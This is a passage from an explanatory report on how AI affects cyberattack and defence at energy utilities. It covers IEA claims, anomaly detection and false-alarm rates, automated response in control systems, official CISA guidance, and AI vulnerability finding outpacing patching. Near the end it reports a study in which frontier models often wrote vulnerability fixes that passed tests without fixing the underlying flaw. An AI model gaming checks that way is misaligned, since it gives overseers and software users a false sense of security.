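The disagreement is partly about what "sophisticated" means. Many utilities have been safe more because few people had the time and skill to attack them than because their defences were strong. If an AI system can try to break into every exposed controller in a country with little effort, a small water company with an old password is in much more danger, even though each attempt is simple. The more immediate problem is old weaknesses that attackers used to overlook, and "more sophisticated" describes this poorly because it suggests ingenious new methods.

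The NCSC sees the main threat to infrastructure as still to come. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's statement, 19 months earlier, that AI had already made attacks on utilities more sophisticated.

The IEA's claim was therefore premature, and the source it cited suggested the opposite. By December 2026 the claim is defensible for cyberattacks in general, if "sophisticated" includes attacks in which AI does most of the work, but it remains weak for energy utilities. The Monterrey attackers never got into a water company's OT, and the American agencies described hackers who were still exploring and preparing. The IEA's newer wording, from April 2026, describes only a risk and fits this evidence much better than the sentence still on its website.

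## How far AI can defend energy systems

AI can help utilities spot intruders and find software flaws, but the IEA offers no measured results showing that AI is becoming critical to their defence. Attacks are so rare among ordinary network events that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, and an automatic response to one could cut off the energy supply it is meant to protect. AI also finds flaws faster than people fix them, which is a particular problem for control systems.

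### The IEA's case for defence

The IEA lists three defensive uses of AI: threat detection, automated response and protection against phishing. An email filter, for example, can compare an invoice with the supplier's earlier messages and detect new bank details or a one-letter change in the sender's address.

The agency also calls for "upskilling, threat mapping and expertise sharing", but doesn't explain what these would involve. At a utility, threat mapping would usually mean working out who might attack, how they could get in and which equipment they could reach. Sharing expertise could be as simple as one company finding malware in a controller and warning others that own the same model.

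The IEA gives no measured results for AI in cyber defence. It gives figures for other uses of AI, such as fault detection that shortens power cuts by 30-50%, and a tool at the French grid company Enedis that predicts windstorm outages with 90% accuracy. Cyber defence is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without it. Still, the agency could have compared how quickly utilities detected intruders with and without AI, or cited someone who had.

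### The "500 times faster" figure

The trade magazine Energy Digital wrote that AI can identify and respond to "physical and digital threats" up to 500 times faster than conventional tools. It mistook a figure about spotting wildfires for a cybersecurity result. That figure is the only number near the IEA's claim about defence.

The figure comes from an Australian research project described in SmartSat CRC's *Fighting fires from space in record time* (2024). The researchers built an AI model small enough to run on a satellite, where it could look for smoke without first sending all the images to the ground. It detected smoke 500 times faster than ground-based processing. The team tested it on simulated satellite images of past fires but had not yet tried it in orbit.

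The comparison was therefore between two ways of analysing satellite images. *Igniting change*, an article on the United Nations disaster website PreventionWeb, shortened this to "traditional ground methods", which sounds like a reference to lookout towers instead. The IEA used nearly the same words in its chapter on energy optimisation, where the claim was still about fires, and broadened it only in the summary.

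The figure of 500 times may not be a good guide even for fires. According to Innovation Places, a South Australian government publication, simulations of a newer smoke detection system suggest an improvement of up to 50% over ground-based analysis. That is a much smaller improvement, although the two tests may have measured different things.

### How anomaly detection works

Older security software mostly looks for known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can also catch new attacks.

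Suppose a utility installs monitoring software at a substation. A sensor copies the messages between the controllers and the control room without interfering with them, and the software records the sender, recipient, time and command of each message. Over several weeks it learns the usual pattern, in which the control room requests readings from each controller every few seconds and an engineer changes the settings perhaps twice a year, always in working hours and from the same laptop.

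The software then scores each new event by how unusual it is and alerts an analyst if the score passes a threshold. A command to open a breaker, sent at 3 a.m. from a computer in the billing department, would score very high.

Control networks suit this method because their machines repeat the same few exchanges all day. Some modern controllers can run small detection models themselves, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency wrote with eight others from the United States and six allied countries.

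But unusual activity is often harmless. A crew replacing a damaged controller after a storm may well connect an unfamiliar laptop in the middle of the night. Attackers' activity can also look normal, as in Ukraine in 2015, when they opened breakers with the electricity companies' own control software. If an intruder is already inside while the software is learning what normal activity looks like, it may treat the intruder's activity as normal.

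### Why most alerts are false

If a utility's network produced 10 million events a day, 10 of them hostile, even a detector that caught 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would produce about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day. Only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

If *h* of *N* events are hostile, and a detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the fraction of alerts that are real is *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*)). Here that is 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000), or about 0.1%.

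If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, checking the false ones takes more than 800 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 100 people. A detector that caught all 10 hostile events would still leave just as many false alerts to check, so reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless events, about one alert in 100 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in a million.

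Detection systems can reduce analysts' workload by grouping related alerts, and another AI model can do the first round of checks. An intruder may also set off several alerts, so analysts don't have to recognise every one. But a vendor that advertises a 99% detection rate without giving the false alarm rate has left out the more important number. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the "base rate of true positives". They also warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime.

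### Automated response in control systems

Automated response is attractive because an automated attack can move faster than an analyst. In an office network, its mistakes usually do little harm. If the software wrongly disconnects a billing clerk's laptop, the clerk loses an hour's work.

In OT, the same mistake could disconnect the controller that shows operators the state of a substation, or stop a pump that a town depends on. A wrong shutdown can cut the supply, and an attacker who knows how the defences react could try to provoke one. People under pressure also make disruptive decisions of this kind. In the Colonial Pipeline case, fuel stopped flowing because the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

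Some responses are safer to automate than others. Software can block a suspicious remote login, lock an account, or cut the link between the office and control networks if the plant can run without it. A person can decide on anything that changes what the equipment does. But this gives an intruder who has already reached the controllers more time to act while that person decides.

### What the official guidance asks of operators

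CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It covers all uses of AI in OT, including maintenance and control as well as security. The agencies tell operators to first consider whether an established tool would do the job, and to keep a human in the loop where AI could control equipment. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

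One of the agencies' main concerns is that AI adds to the attack surface. Some operational technology now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and attackers can try to manipulate the AI system itself. The agencies therefore prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in. For example, a transformer could send its temperature readings to an outside server, where a model predicts failures and advises an engineer. An intruder who took over the model could give the engineer bad advice, but could not use that connection to reach the transformer.

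The data also needs protection, because network diagrams and equipment lists would help an attacker understand the site, which is the hardest part of an attack. The agencies want vendors to disclose where their products contain AI and where the models run, and to let operators turn AI features off. Operators should test AI away from live equipment first and make sure they can return to conventional automation or manual control if it fails. That requires staff who still know how to run the plant by hand.

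All of this is voluntary. Contributors to the guidance include Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell AI-based detection, so its caution doesn't come from opponents of the technology. The IEA also expects regulation of AI to be especially strict where safety or security is at stake, as in electricity networks.

### Staff shortages

AI could help utilities that can't hire enough security staff. In its 2023 commentary, the IEA found that American power utilities offered new cybersecurity employees an average of USD 81,800 a year in 2021 and 2022, while finance and insurance companies offered more than USD 100,000. The agency put the worldwide shortage of cybersecurity workers at 3.4 million in 2022.

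Utilities' pay offers were competitive from 2010 to 2013 but then failed to keep up with inflation. Utilities also tended to hire in reaction to attacks, with job advertisements jumping after an incident. In one survey the agency cites, 62% of respondents at utilities either did not believe their organisation had the skills and tools to protect itself or did not know whether it did.

Software that sorts alerts or drafts incident reports would let a small team do more. But somebody has to set it up, adjust its threshold and recognise when it is wrong, and the IEA's 2025 report finds that AI skills are scarcer in energy than in other sectors. A badly adjusted detector would make the shortage worse by giving the team thousands of false alarms to check. Small utilities need the help most, but the fixed costs of cybersecurity are relatively higher for them.

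### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws.

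Fixes have come much more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a review of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws in early November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, or 4%, as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. It had not yet reported the remaining 193.

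Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count, listing 629 of the 5,087 flaws disclosed by 2 November as patched, or 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this number includes every flaw for which maintainers released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. That probably makes it the better measure, but about seven in eight flaws still have no known fix. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and quietly fixed in their own products.

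AI can find possible flaws faster than people can check them. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to check the reports they receive, and some are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws in real software. They varied the instructions and had the models work in a single attempt, with feedback from a checking tool, or with freedom to explore. A fix counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

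Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But the finding matters for operational technology (OT), where a fix that slightly changes how a program behaves could stop a machine.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

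Defenders have some advantages. They have their own network diagrams, which an intruder would have to steal or reconstruct, and they can search their software for flaws before anyone attacks it. Some also get early access to the most capable AI models.

These advantages help a utility less if it can't act on what it learns. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (reported by Townsend, 2026, in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (reported by Poireault, 2026, in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The gap is large, although the two figures measure different things and neither is specific to energy.

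Patching OT usually takes even longer. A utility may need the manufacturer's approval for a patch, a test on spare equipment and a planned shutdown to install it. Some old controllers will never get a patch. Publishing a fix can increase the danger for a utility that can't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

In the near future, AI will probably help defenders most in office systems, where they can patch quickly and undo a mistaken response. Attackers have the advantage against old control equipment that its owners have left exposed. The owners don't need AI to disconnect this equipment, and Patrick Miller notes in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* that although they can't patch it within three days, they can control how long it stays reachable from the internet.
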